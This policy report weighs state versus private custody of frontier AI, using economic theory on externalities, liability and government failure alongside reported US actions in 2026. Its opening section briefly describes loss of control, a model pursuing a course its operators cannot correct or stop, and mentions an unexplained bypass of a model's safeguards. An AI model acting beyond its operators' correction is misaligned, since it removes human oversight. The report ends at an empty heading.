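# Governments or Private Developers: Who Should Hold the Risks of Frontier AI?

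## What it means to hold frontier AI risk, and who holds it now

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of it. The American ones, known in the field as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and China has several more. For years these companies decided almost alone what to build and when to sell it. In 2026 the United States government began to claim a say in those decisions, sometimes by request and sometimes by order. Specialists had long debated who should hold the risks of such systems, and that debate now became an ordinary political dispute.

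A lab first trains a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialized chips. This produces the model weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The lab then trains the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests, tests it for dangerous abilities, and decides whether to release it and to whom. The leading American labs mostly keep their best weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights, and after that nobody can withdraw the model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the Chinese lab Z.ai marketed its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as one that any business could download and run on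 its own machines.

The harms people fear from frontier AI differ in who causes them. Accidents are unintended. A model makes a wrong decision inside a system that acts on it immediately or, in the extreme case of loss of control, pursues a course its operators can no longer correct or stop. Misuse is committed by outsiders with bad aims, who bypass a commercial model's safeguards or steal its weights. Abuse is committed by the holder, a company or government that uses a system it lawfully controls against citizens, customers or rivals.

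Both of the last two worries came up in practice in 2026. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic also refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. Reducing one risk can increase another. Weights locked in a guarded facility are harder to steal, but fewer people can see what the holder does with them. A government that takes a system from a careless company also adds it to the police and the army it already commands.

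### Custody and its parts

In this report, custody means the power to decide how to build, secure, release, use and stop a frontier system. Public debate tends to reduce this to whether the state should "nationalize" the labs. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the word is too blunt, since a government can gain control of a model's release and use long before it seizes a company. It is more useful to divide custody into six powers.

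Ownership is legal title to the company and its models, and it brings the profits and the right to choose the managers. Security of the weights means keeping thieves and disloyal insiders from copying the model. Release authority is the power to decide whether to make a model available and to whom. Rules of use determine what people with access may do. For example, they may ban writing malicious software or limit military targeting. Inspection is the right to examine a model, its test results and the lab's conduct, but an inspector with no other power can only warn of danger. The power to stop development can be used during training, before there is anything to release, so it matters most where a model could do damage inside the lab before any customer uses it.

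Different parties can hold these powers over the same model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Mythos 5 and its publicly sold version, Fable 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. For a little over two weeks, the state decided who could use a product that Anthropic had built, paid for and still owned. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then relaxed the controls and Fable 5 returned worldwide.

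Cloud companies are also involved, alongside labs and governments, because frontier models run largely in the data centers of a few of them. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that one, Amazon Web Services, had alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The essay suggests that the lab, its cloud provider and the government may end up sharing control over release.

### From self-regulation to a multinational project

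The possible arrangements form a rough range, ordered by how much of custody leaves the company.

- Under self-regulation, companies set and police their own safety rules, and no outside body can compel them.
- Under binding rules, a legislature imposes duties on the labs, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.
- Under soft nationalization, the lab stays private while the state gains decisive say through contracts, export rules, access rights or shares.
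- Under hard nationalization, the state takes ownership of a lab or runs frontier development itself.
- In a multinational project, several states would jointly pay for and govern one frontier developer, so that no single government held it.

At the end of 2026, the United States combines self-regulation, binding rules and soft nationalization. The voluntary accord of 29 September is self-regulation with the president's signature (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). California's frontier safety law, SB 53, has been binding since January 2026, but the state is still deciding what it will require in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the state's choices about this as a model for other governments. The June order to Anthropic is an example of soft nationalization.

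The categories in this list are less distinct than they look, because a formally voluntary scheme can be hard to refuse. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes compulsory licensing. Within weeks, according to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believed that the government expected early access regardless of the text. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system.

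### The levers open to a government

*Soft Nationalization*, an August 2024 paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the most complete list of what a government can do short of seizure. It set out thirteen groups of measures, most of them ranging from light supervision to something close to ownership. The paper was meant to forecast American policy and recommended none of these measures. It predicted that Washington would use more of them, and use them more forcefully, as worries about national security grew.

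| Family of levers | Light form | Heavy form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on a lab's customers and incidents | Government liaisons stationed permanently in the lab |
| Management | Official advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of a lab's teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a threshold |
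| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | State control of every use |
| Computing power | A register of chips and clusters | State ownership of the clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of the intellectual property |
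| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Mandatory practices and government attack tests |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | An off switch in federal hands |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

*Soft Nationalization* cited American precedents for several heavy forms of government control, including the government's intervention in the boards and management of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and its majority stake in General Motors in 2009. It judged a complete takeover unlikely, however, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars and had woven their AI work into the rest of their business. It added that officials would fear losing the country's technical lead and could get most of what they wanted by less drastic means. In the discussion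 under the paper, a reader objected that these reasons apply in normal times, and that a government frightened enough of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would find its way past the legal and financial obstacles. The reply was that control and ownership are separate, and that a state which already controls the uses it cares about gains little by buying the company. That answers the objection only if the state is worried about use. A government that feared the training itself would want the power to stop it, and a say over the company's customers does not provide that power.

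In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By mid-June 2026 The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was under way in the United States and that hard nationalization was an option for a crisis. It expected the government to escalate in stages. The government would first seek information through reports and evaluations, then a say over who may use risky models, and then the integration of labs into classified and military work. It would consider outright seizure only if all these steps failed or a disaster struck.

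Events have not followed that order. At the federal level, visibility still depends largely on the labs' consent. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that in May 2026 those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to models before release. None of the five was legally required to do so. Yet the next month the government twice used one of the heavier levers on customers, first with Anthropic's models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the second case the first time Washington had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Customers needed government clearance until officials approved a general release in early July. Labs had also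 begun to be integrated into secret work. According to reports in early June, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The federal government was therefore deciding who could buy certain models, and using one of them for intelligence work, before any standing rule required labs to show it their models.

Other forms of government control have changed little. Trump showed interest in public stakes in the labs in early June 2026, and the government already held shares in the chipmaker Intel, but the labs were still privately owned when The Cairo Review went to press. A federal off switch is only a proposal. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill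 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the federal government block model releases and would also override state AI laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026) noted on 13 November that any such law would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

Meanwhile, the labs continue to decide whether and when to release their models. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra around early August after the model triggered the company's safety protocols, then released it a month later with a warning about its hacking ability. At the end of September, OpenAI pulled another planned release over security worries.

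### Who holds each power in the United States, December 2026

| Power | Holder | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private companies and their investors | The Cairo Review, June 2026 |
| Security of the weights | The labs; the federal order on frontier models sets no security standard for them | White House, 2 June 2026 |
| Release authority | The labs in law; in practice shared with federal officials, who restricted access to models from two labs | Restrictions of June and July 2026; testing framework still unpublished when Conner wrote, 13 October 2026 |
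| Rules of use | The labs, through their terms and contracts; the Pentagon disputes their right to limit military use | The Cairo Review, on events of early 2026 |
| Inspection | Federal testers, with the labs' consent; external auditors whom the companies have promised to engage; California, through compulsory incident reports | Tom's Hardware, May 2026; Rugaber and colleagues, 30 September 2026; Graylin and Rosenwasser, on a law in force since January 2026 |
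| Power to stop development | The labs; Congress has passed no law that gives it to a federal body | Londono, 13 November 2026 |

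## Market failure and government failure

Economists have argued for a century about when moving powers like these from companies to the state improves matters. In the theory of market failure, private incentives lead to a worse result for society than is attainable. In the theory of government failure, officials' incentives or lack of knowledge make state action worse than the available alternatives. Advocates of state custody tend to draw on the first theory, and their opponents on the second.

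### Harm to third parties

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of how a profitable action can leave society poorer. Suppose A sells something to B and thereby harms C, who took no part in the sale and has no practical way to make A pay. Economists now call C's loss an externality. Pigou's examples included factory smoke, which left townspeople with extra washing bills; alcohol sales, which made more police and prisons necessary; and foreign investments that helped bring on a war. Because A does not bear these costs, A does too much of whatever causes them. Pigou proposed taxing harmful activities and subsidizing those with good side effects.

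People whose hospital or bank could be attacked by someone using a frontier model are in C's position. A tax on release could in principle make the lab take them into account, but the state would have to know how large to make it. Officials can estimate the cost of smoke from laundry bills, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the tax.

The courts offer another remedy, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it. This works only as far as the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed firms that could cause more damage than they could pay for. An owner with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that it ought not to build, one capable of causing billions in losses, and may then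 spend too little on running it safely.

Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y and takes too little care.

Here is the same problem with invented figures for a frontier lab. The lab gains $100bn if it releases a model before its rivals. The model has a 1% chance of causing $100tn of harm, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output. The lab is worth $1tn and cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is 1% of $1tn, or $10bn, so it releases the model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $100tn, or $1tn. If the total benefit of the release, including the lab's profit, is $300bn, society should refuse. The lab can reach the wrong decision without malice or a mistaken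 forecast, because it would release the model at any risk below 10%, while society should refuse at any risk above 0.3%.

Suppose a safety measure costs $8bn and halves the risk. This is worth $500bn to society but only $5bn to the lab, so the lab skips the measure under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes. Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less than due care, gives a stronger incentive. The lab would adopt the measure because spending $8bn would remove its whole expected liability of $10bn. But it would then pay nothing for the remaining risk, so it would still release the model at a 0.5% risk, when society's expected loss is $500bn against a benefit of $300bn. A court would also need to know what due care means for frontier AI, which developers are still working out.

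Shavell also considered compulsory insurance. Firms with few assets will not buy enough voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. If the law made the lab in the example insure itself fully, a fair premium would be $1tn, its entire value, and it would not release. But no insurer could pay out $100tn either. Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how careful the customer is. Direct safety regulation does not depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards, but Shavell pointed out that it works only as well as the regulator can write suitable rules.

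### Safety as a public good, and the race

Private labs also spend too little on safety research that benefits everyone. Once a lab publishes a way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, every competitor can use it, and the public is a little safer whether or not it paid. Economists call this a public good. The right amount of a public good is reached when the cost of one more unit equals its total value to everyone. A lab considers only the value to itself, so it funds too little. Pigou considered fundamental scientific research among the most important cases of this kind. The argument does not cover all safety work, since a model that leaks a customer's files loses sales, which gives the lab a strong reason to fix it.

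Competition makes the problem worse when being first is valuable. Suppose two labs have models like the one above, again with invented figures, and each can release now or spend six months removing the risk. If both wait, they split the market and earn $50bn each. If only one releases now, it earns $100bn minus an expected loss of $10bn, or $90bn, and the other earns nothing. If both release now, each earns $50bn minus the same expected loss, or $40bn. Each lab therefore does better by releasing now, whether the other waits ($90bn rather than $50bn) or releases ($40bn rather than nothing). So both release, each is $10bn worse off than if both had waited, and the public faces two risks instead of none.

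This structure, the prisoner's dilemma, explains how a lab can sincerely ask for regulation while doing what it wants regulators to forbid. A rule that bound both labs would make both richer. The dilemma also shows that who owns the labs may matter less than how many competitors there are. Two governments that each want to be the first to have the decisive system face the same choice, and if one takes over its own labs, that does not slow the other. But the model leaves out reputation and assumes that the first release takes the whole market. A lab that expects to keep most of its customers after a six-month delay has much less reason to rush.

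### Why governments fail

Pigou wrote that a market failure makes only a provisional case for state intervention, because public authorities are themselves subject to ignorance, pressure from organized groups and corruption. His later critics often overlooked this and usually charged that the Pigouvian model assumes an all-knowing and benevolent state. AIER, a free-market research institute, accepts that charge against his followers but counts Pigou himself among the founders of the critique.

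Friedrich Hayek developed the point about ignorance in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular circumstances they could never report to a central office. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without reporting it. An agency that decided who may use a frontier model would have to guess which hospital or small software firm needs it most. Lab engineers likewise know things about their own system that never get reported. But a price reflects only what somebody pays for, and the price of a model does not reflect C's risk. Governments also have some of the scattered knowledge. An intelligence service may know who is trying to steal the weights when the lab does not.

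Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), applies economists' assumptions about business to politics. Voters, legislators and officials pursue their own goals, including votes, careers and convictions, under whatever rules they face. Buchanan and Tullock also observed that collective decisions create externalities, because a majority or an official can impose burdens on people who never agreed to them. Requiring more people to consent reduces those burdens but slows decisions. In the case of the June 2026 order to Anthropic, one department acted quickly, and customers around the world lost a product without having a say.

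The best-known application is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A few firms with a great deal at stake will organize, fund campaigns and follow every clause of a rule, while millions of consumers who each lose a few dollars will not. Stigler wrote that firms want the state to give them money, keep out new competitors, curb substitutes (or help complementary products), and fix prices. He expected them to prefer barriers to money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. In his example, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5bn or more a year, when $2.5bn in cash would have suited the industry as well. When he wrote, the federal board that regulated airlines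 had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's theory does not hold universally. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the US government deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of his article, and that it had also imposed environmental rules that industry fought. They add that his statistics on truck weights, which he read as evidence of the railways' influence, may partly reflect the fact that heavy trucks are less dangerous in thinly populated states. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, takes a milder view that is more useful for AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that safety rules can do good overall and still favour large firms. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a small innovator proportionally more, and the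 American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. A licence for frontier models could likewise prevent accidents while protecting the existing labs from competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the danger of capture is also a reason to oppose nationalization.

If the state owned the lab outright, there would be no separate company to capture the regulator. But the problems described in Charles Wolf's *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978) would remain. Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted a theory of government failure as orderly as the existing theory of market failure. He argued that government outputs such as national defence and sound regulation are hard to measure and usually come from a single agency, with no profit-and-loss account to show that a programme is failing or force it to close. He also argued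 that politicians gain more from announcing a remedy than from making it work, and look no further ahead than their time in office.

Wolf derived four kinds of failure from these conditions. Costs rise because nobody undercuts the agency. Policies have side effects in distant places, as when American aircraft noise standards caused friction with Britain and France over Concorde. Some officials gain power over others and may use it unfairly. Wolf considered the fourth kind central and called it "internalities", the private goals that an agency adopts because it cannot measure its real output. These goals include a bigger budget, advanced technology for its own sake, and secret information. During the Vietnam War, Wolf wrote, the service took five extra years to introduce a very effective propeller-driven gunship, largely because it regarded the aircraft as a technological step backward. Staff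 of the National Security Council under Henry Kissinger advanced by collecting and protecting information that nobody else had.

The last two goals matter for a state AI lab. An agency that prizes the newest technology could push for the next model as hard as any company. One that prizes exclusive information would be a poor source of warnings about its own system. Wolf wrote that it is in general indeterminate whether government failures or market failures are greater. He thought economists could usually predict the direction of either kind of failure much better than its size.

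### The official's decision

Suppose an official, instead of the lab, decides on the release in the earlier example. The official neither receives the $100bn nor pays any of the $100tn. If a successful launch brings credit and a disaster would do the official no harm, perhaps because it would happen under a successor, the official approves the release at any level of risk. The lab's incentives have the same defect, but less severely, because the lab stands to lose $1tn.

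Officials can make the opposite mistake and block a model that society should release. Suppose a much safer model offers the same $300bn benefit with a 0.01% chance of the $100tn disaster. Society's expected loss is only $10bn, so it should release the model. But the official refuses, because the benefit is spread over millions of people who will give the official no credit, while an accident would end the official's career. These invented figures illustrate how each risk holder's choice depends on the ratio between what that holder personally gains and loses.

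| Who decides | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $300bn | $100tn | 0.3% |
| The lab | $100bn | $1tn | 10% |
| Official who gets credit and blame | Credit worth one year's salary | Career worth 20 years' salary | 5% |
| Official who gets only credit | Credit worth one year's salary | Nothing | Any |
| Official who gets only blame | Nothing | Career worth 20 years' salary | None |

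Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, expects something like the last row. Khanna argues that bureaucracies favour caution and accountability, so nationalized labs might produce safer AI but would very likely produce slower and less capable AI. That is plausible for a civilian licensing office, but the official who gets only credit may be the better model for a military programme racing a foreign rival.

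Pigou thought better institutions could reduce these defects. He recommended commissions of specially chosen experts who would serve long terms and be largely free of electoral pressure. One of his examples was the American commission that regulated the railways. Decades later, Stigler cited the same commission as one that served the railways, and added that preaching to its members would change nothing unless its political support changed. Long terms alone do not protect a commission from the influence of an industry it deals with every day.

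### Comparing real custodians

Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) warns against comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one, a mistake he called the "nirvana approach". He wanted economists to compare arrangements that could actually exist. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that nobody can establish this by examining only the private firms. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens someone who makes this mistake to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

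In a passage that the blog Farmer Hayek (2015) quotes, Demsetz allowed an ideal as a yardstick, provided that the analyst measures every practical alternative against it. His warning therefore applies to both camps. It rules out comparing a reckless lab with a wise and incorruptible agency, as well as comparing a clumsy agency with a competitive market in which companies pay for the harm they cause, since no such market exists for catastrophic harm.

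A simple rule follows for the choice between a lab and a state, if the main fear about the lab is an accident and the main fear about the state is abuse. State custody is better only if

(fall in accident risk × accident harm) > (rise in abuse risk × abuse harm).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a transfer to the state cuts the risk of an accident from 2% to 1% but raises the risk of abuse from 0.5% to 2%. Because the risk of abuse rises by 1.5 percentage points and the risk of an accident falls by only 1, the transfer is worthwhile only if an accident would be more than 1.5 times as bad as abuse. If strong courts and inspectors held the risk of abuse to 1%, an accident would only have to be more than half as bad as abuse. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the transfer if one thinks a lasting dictatorship would be worse than a catastrophic accident and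 the other does not.

The rule omits the cost of excessive caution. If the accident would cost $100tn and the abuse $50tn, the transfer saves $1tn in expected accidents and adds $750bn in expected abuse, a net gain of $250bn. But if the state also blocks a useful model worth $300bn, the transfer is a mistake. A fuller comparison would also count misuse by outsiders, which the transfer could increase or reduce, since a state may guard the weights better but also attract more determined thieves.

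### When the harm cannot be undone

Most of these theories are based on harms that a society survives and can learn from. The R Street Institute credits American success in technology to entrepreneurs who are free to "experiment, iterate, fail, and try again". That fairly describes how most software progresses, but it assumes that somebody can still try again after a failure. Hayek's argument has the same limit, because a market can find out what works by discarding failures only if it survives them.

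The theories of Pigou and Shavell also deal poorly with a permanent loss of control over AI. Compensation and lawsuits come after the harm, when there might be no court left to hear the case. Taxes and insurance premiums come beforehand, but nobody can calculate them from past frequencies when the first such loss may be the only one. That leaves prior restraint through rules and inspection as the main remedy, which gives the state a larger role than these theories assign it for ordinary accidents.

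Yet the theory of capture also assumes that failures can be corrected. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the airline board in the late 1970s, described it as captured, and he worked with Congress to abolish it. If a government used a decisive AI capability against its opponents, there might be no Congress able to make such a correction. When others can no longer check those in control, the concentration of power is as permanent as many accidents. Irreversibility therefore raises the stakes on both sides of the break-even rule, and anyone who treats an accident as infinitely bad has no grounds for treating permanent tyranny as only finitely bad.

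It also makes waiting more valuable. In the first example, immediate release has an expected value of minus $700bn, and refusal is worth nothing. If a test could show for certain whether the model is the one in a hundred that causes disaster, and the delay cost society $30bn, testing first would be worth $267bn, since society would still get its $300bn 99 times in 100. The lab would give up at most $9bn for the same test, and would skip it if the delay let a rival take the market. Real tests are less conclusive, and delay also does permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies before a new drug arrives. Even so, an official who gets only blame would have no reason ever to declare the testing finished.

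## The case that private labs are unfit to hold the risk

Critics of private custody include socialists, a security technologist, a former AI executive and, on some points, the heads of the labs themselves. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and about who should take over, but most of them rely on some of these premises:

1. A failure of frontier AI could harm everyone, including people who never dealt with the lab.
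2. Those people did not choose the executives who take the risk, and they cannot remove them.
3. Profit and rivalry penalize a lab that is more cautious than its competitors.
4. A lab knows more about its models than any outsider does, and it chooses what to disclose.
5. A lab can withdraw its safety promises.

Critics of private control conclude that private labs should not have the last word on how to build and release frontier AI. None of the five premises depends on anyone's bad character, though some critics do make that accusation. Gizmodo argued for outright nationalization because, it said, the labs belong to a handful of men who are intent on getting rich and will never put the public interest first. That argument would no longer apply if better people took charge, so each premise is worth testing against a lab whose leaders sincerely want to prevent harm.

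### Who bears the risk and who chooses it

The first premise applies the economists' point about harm to third parties to catastrophe. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) supported it with evidence from inside the industry. He reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman wondered whether such forecasts were sincere or a way to impress investors, and complained that outsiders cannot tell. One researcher's estimate is weak evidence of how large the risk is, but if it is sincere, it shows that some of the people building these systems believe they are taking an enormous risk on everyone else's behalf.

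Ackerman also attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1bn of damage. He read this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful.

The argument that private labs are unfit to hold the risk can rest on economic harm rather than extinction. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the danger of mass unemployment and of a crash if the investment boom ends. Either would hurt people who have never used a chatbot.

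Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company that worked with Caltech, expressed the second premise in a 2023 essay for Politico, available on Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He asked whether "AI's nuclear codes" should be controlled by chief executives who answer to a few billionaire shareholders or by a government that answers to its citizens. He compared letting the big technology companies run AI unfettered to President Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse.

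A lab with good intentions still exposes strangers to risk, and nobody elected it. Anthropic may have protected many people by withholding Mythos, but GZERO Media pointed out that the company had no obligation to do so.

The second premise supports public rules more directly than public ownership. Like AI labs, carmakers and drug companies are unelected, which shows that a firm does not need a popular mandate to sell something dangerous. But those firms work within safety rules that legislatures wrote, and Congress has written no comparable rules for frontier models.

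### Rivalry and the careful lab

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, gives the critics' account of the AI race in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He describes companies that each justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival, such as a Chinese lab or an American one that publishes its weights. Once everyone reasons this way, they mistake speed for safety, so a pause looks reckless.

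The best evidence for this premise comes from Anthropic. In 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company explained that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic listed what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and said it could not commit to doing all of it alone. It kept this reasoning in version 3.4, effective 8 July, along with an admission that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

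Other statements from lab leaders support this case. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a model before ChatGPT but chose to wait, which had "real commercial consequences". Sam Altman of OpenAI has mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

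The third premise therefore holds for a well-meaning lab. But Anthropic drew the stronger conclusion that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which does not automatically follow. Pausing does so only if the lab, by continuing, reduces its rivals' risk by more than it adds itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and a careless rival adds 3. If the careful lab stops and the rival's risk stays the same, the total falls from 4% to 3%. Stopping makes matters worse only if the rival's own risk rises above 4% as a result, perhaps because the rival had been borrowing the careful lab's safety research or felt pressure to match its safeguards. A careful lab may have that much effect on its rivals, but the effect is very hard to measure, and the lab making the judgement has a commercial reason to carry on.

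There is some evidence of such influence. Amodei told the Council that rivals issued similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. They note that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also worry that other companies could treat Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own.

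Anthropic promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. It also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can show that its own risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case critics of the race fear most.

Lawsuits and the risk to a lab's reputation, which defenders of private custody cite, do discourage ordinary failures. But liability is a much weaker deterrent to a catastrophe, for the reason Shavell gave, and a lab's reputation suffers only from what outsiders find out.

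### What outsiders can check

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcome these reports but observe that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must submit a report to an independent reviewer only if the model passes a very high capability threshold and the company considers the redactions significant. Anthropic's older policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it would then have to adopt costly safeguards or even pause. Honest researchers would feel that pressure too, because test results are often ambiguous.

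Government testing fills only part of the gap. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) objects that tests of public products miss dangers that arise inside the labs. Sexton's *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, argues that the federal testing center's $15m budget is too small for systematic work and calls for mandatory vetting before release.

Jennings considers technical transparency a mirage, so he doubts that disclosure would help much. In 2014 his lab was training a system called NeuralEye to recognize faces. A colleague showed it a photograph of his eight-year-old son, who was not among the 14,000 faces in its collection, and it picked the colleague as the third-closest match. Nobody had taught it to look for family resemblance. The engineer who wrote the algorithm could not explain the result, and Jennings, who had access to all the code and data,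 still cannot.

If he is right, a state that took over a lab would understand its models little better than the company did. But a lab knows some things that outsiders do not, including its test results, its security breaches and how often staff overrule a safety concern. An inspector could check those without understanding how the models work, so the fourth premise still holds in this narrower form.

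The fifth premise is the easiest to document. Anthropic's published history of its policy and the July update show nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were technical, but the February one was not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi treats it as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They point out that the promise to pause was never as firm as many people believed, because since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. They fault the company for not correcting that impression, but note that it weakened none of its existing safeguards. They also prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

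Both readings support the premise. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps govern the company, and it only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Governments also withdraw rules, as President Trump did with President Biden's reporting requirements, but voters can remove the officials responsible.

### A perfectly safe lab

If a lab's models never escaped control and no thief or saboteur could exploit the lab, the safety argument against it would no longer apply. Critics who object to private power as such would still object, because the lab's executives would still decide whom the models serve, what they refuse to do and which kinds of work to automate first.

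*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a June essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk of AI. O'Sullivan goes further and treats talk of catastrophe as a bid for power. He argues that companies present themselves as indispensable guardians by warning of extinction while racing to build the thing they warn about, and that people then stop asking about the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. His argument may explain why a company would exaggerate the danger, but it does not show that the danger is small.

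The safety argument and the democratic argument can call for different remedies. A commission of unelected experts might make AI much safer while giving citizens hardly more say than they have now. An elected government with full control might choose to race to develop AI. State ownership does not automatically satisfy the democratic critics either. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) asks that public investment in AI be accountable to people beyond the technology and defense industries, above all to people AI has already harmed, and leaves open whether AI should have a place in the economy at all.

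Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) endorses Senator Bernie Sanders's argument for his proposed 50% public stake, which is that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. Jennings adds that American taxpayers funded seven decades of the underlying research. These arguments support giving the public a share of the profits more strongly than they support public control, because a government can collect a dividend without deciding which models to release.

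### What the critics would do with the labs

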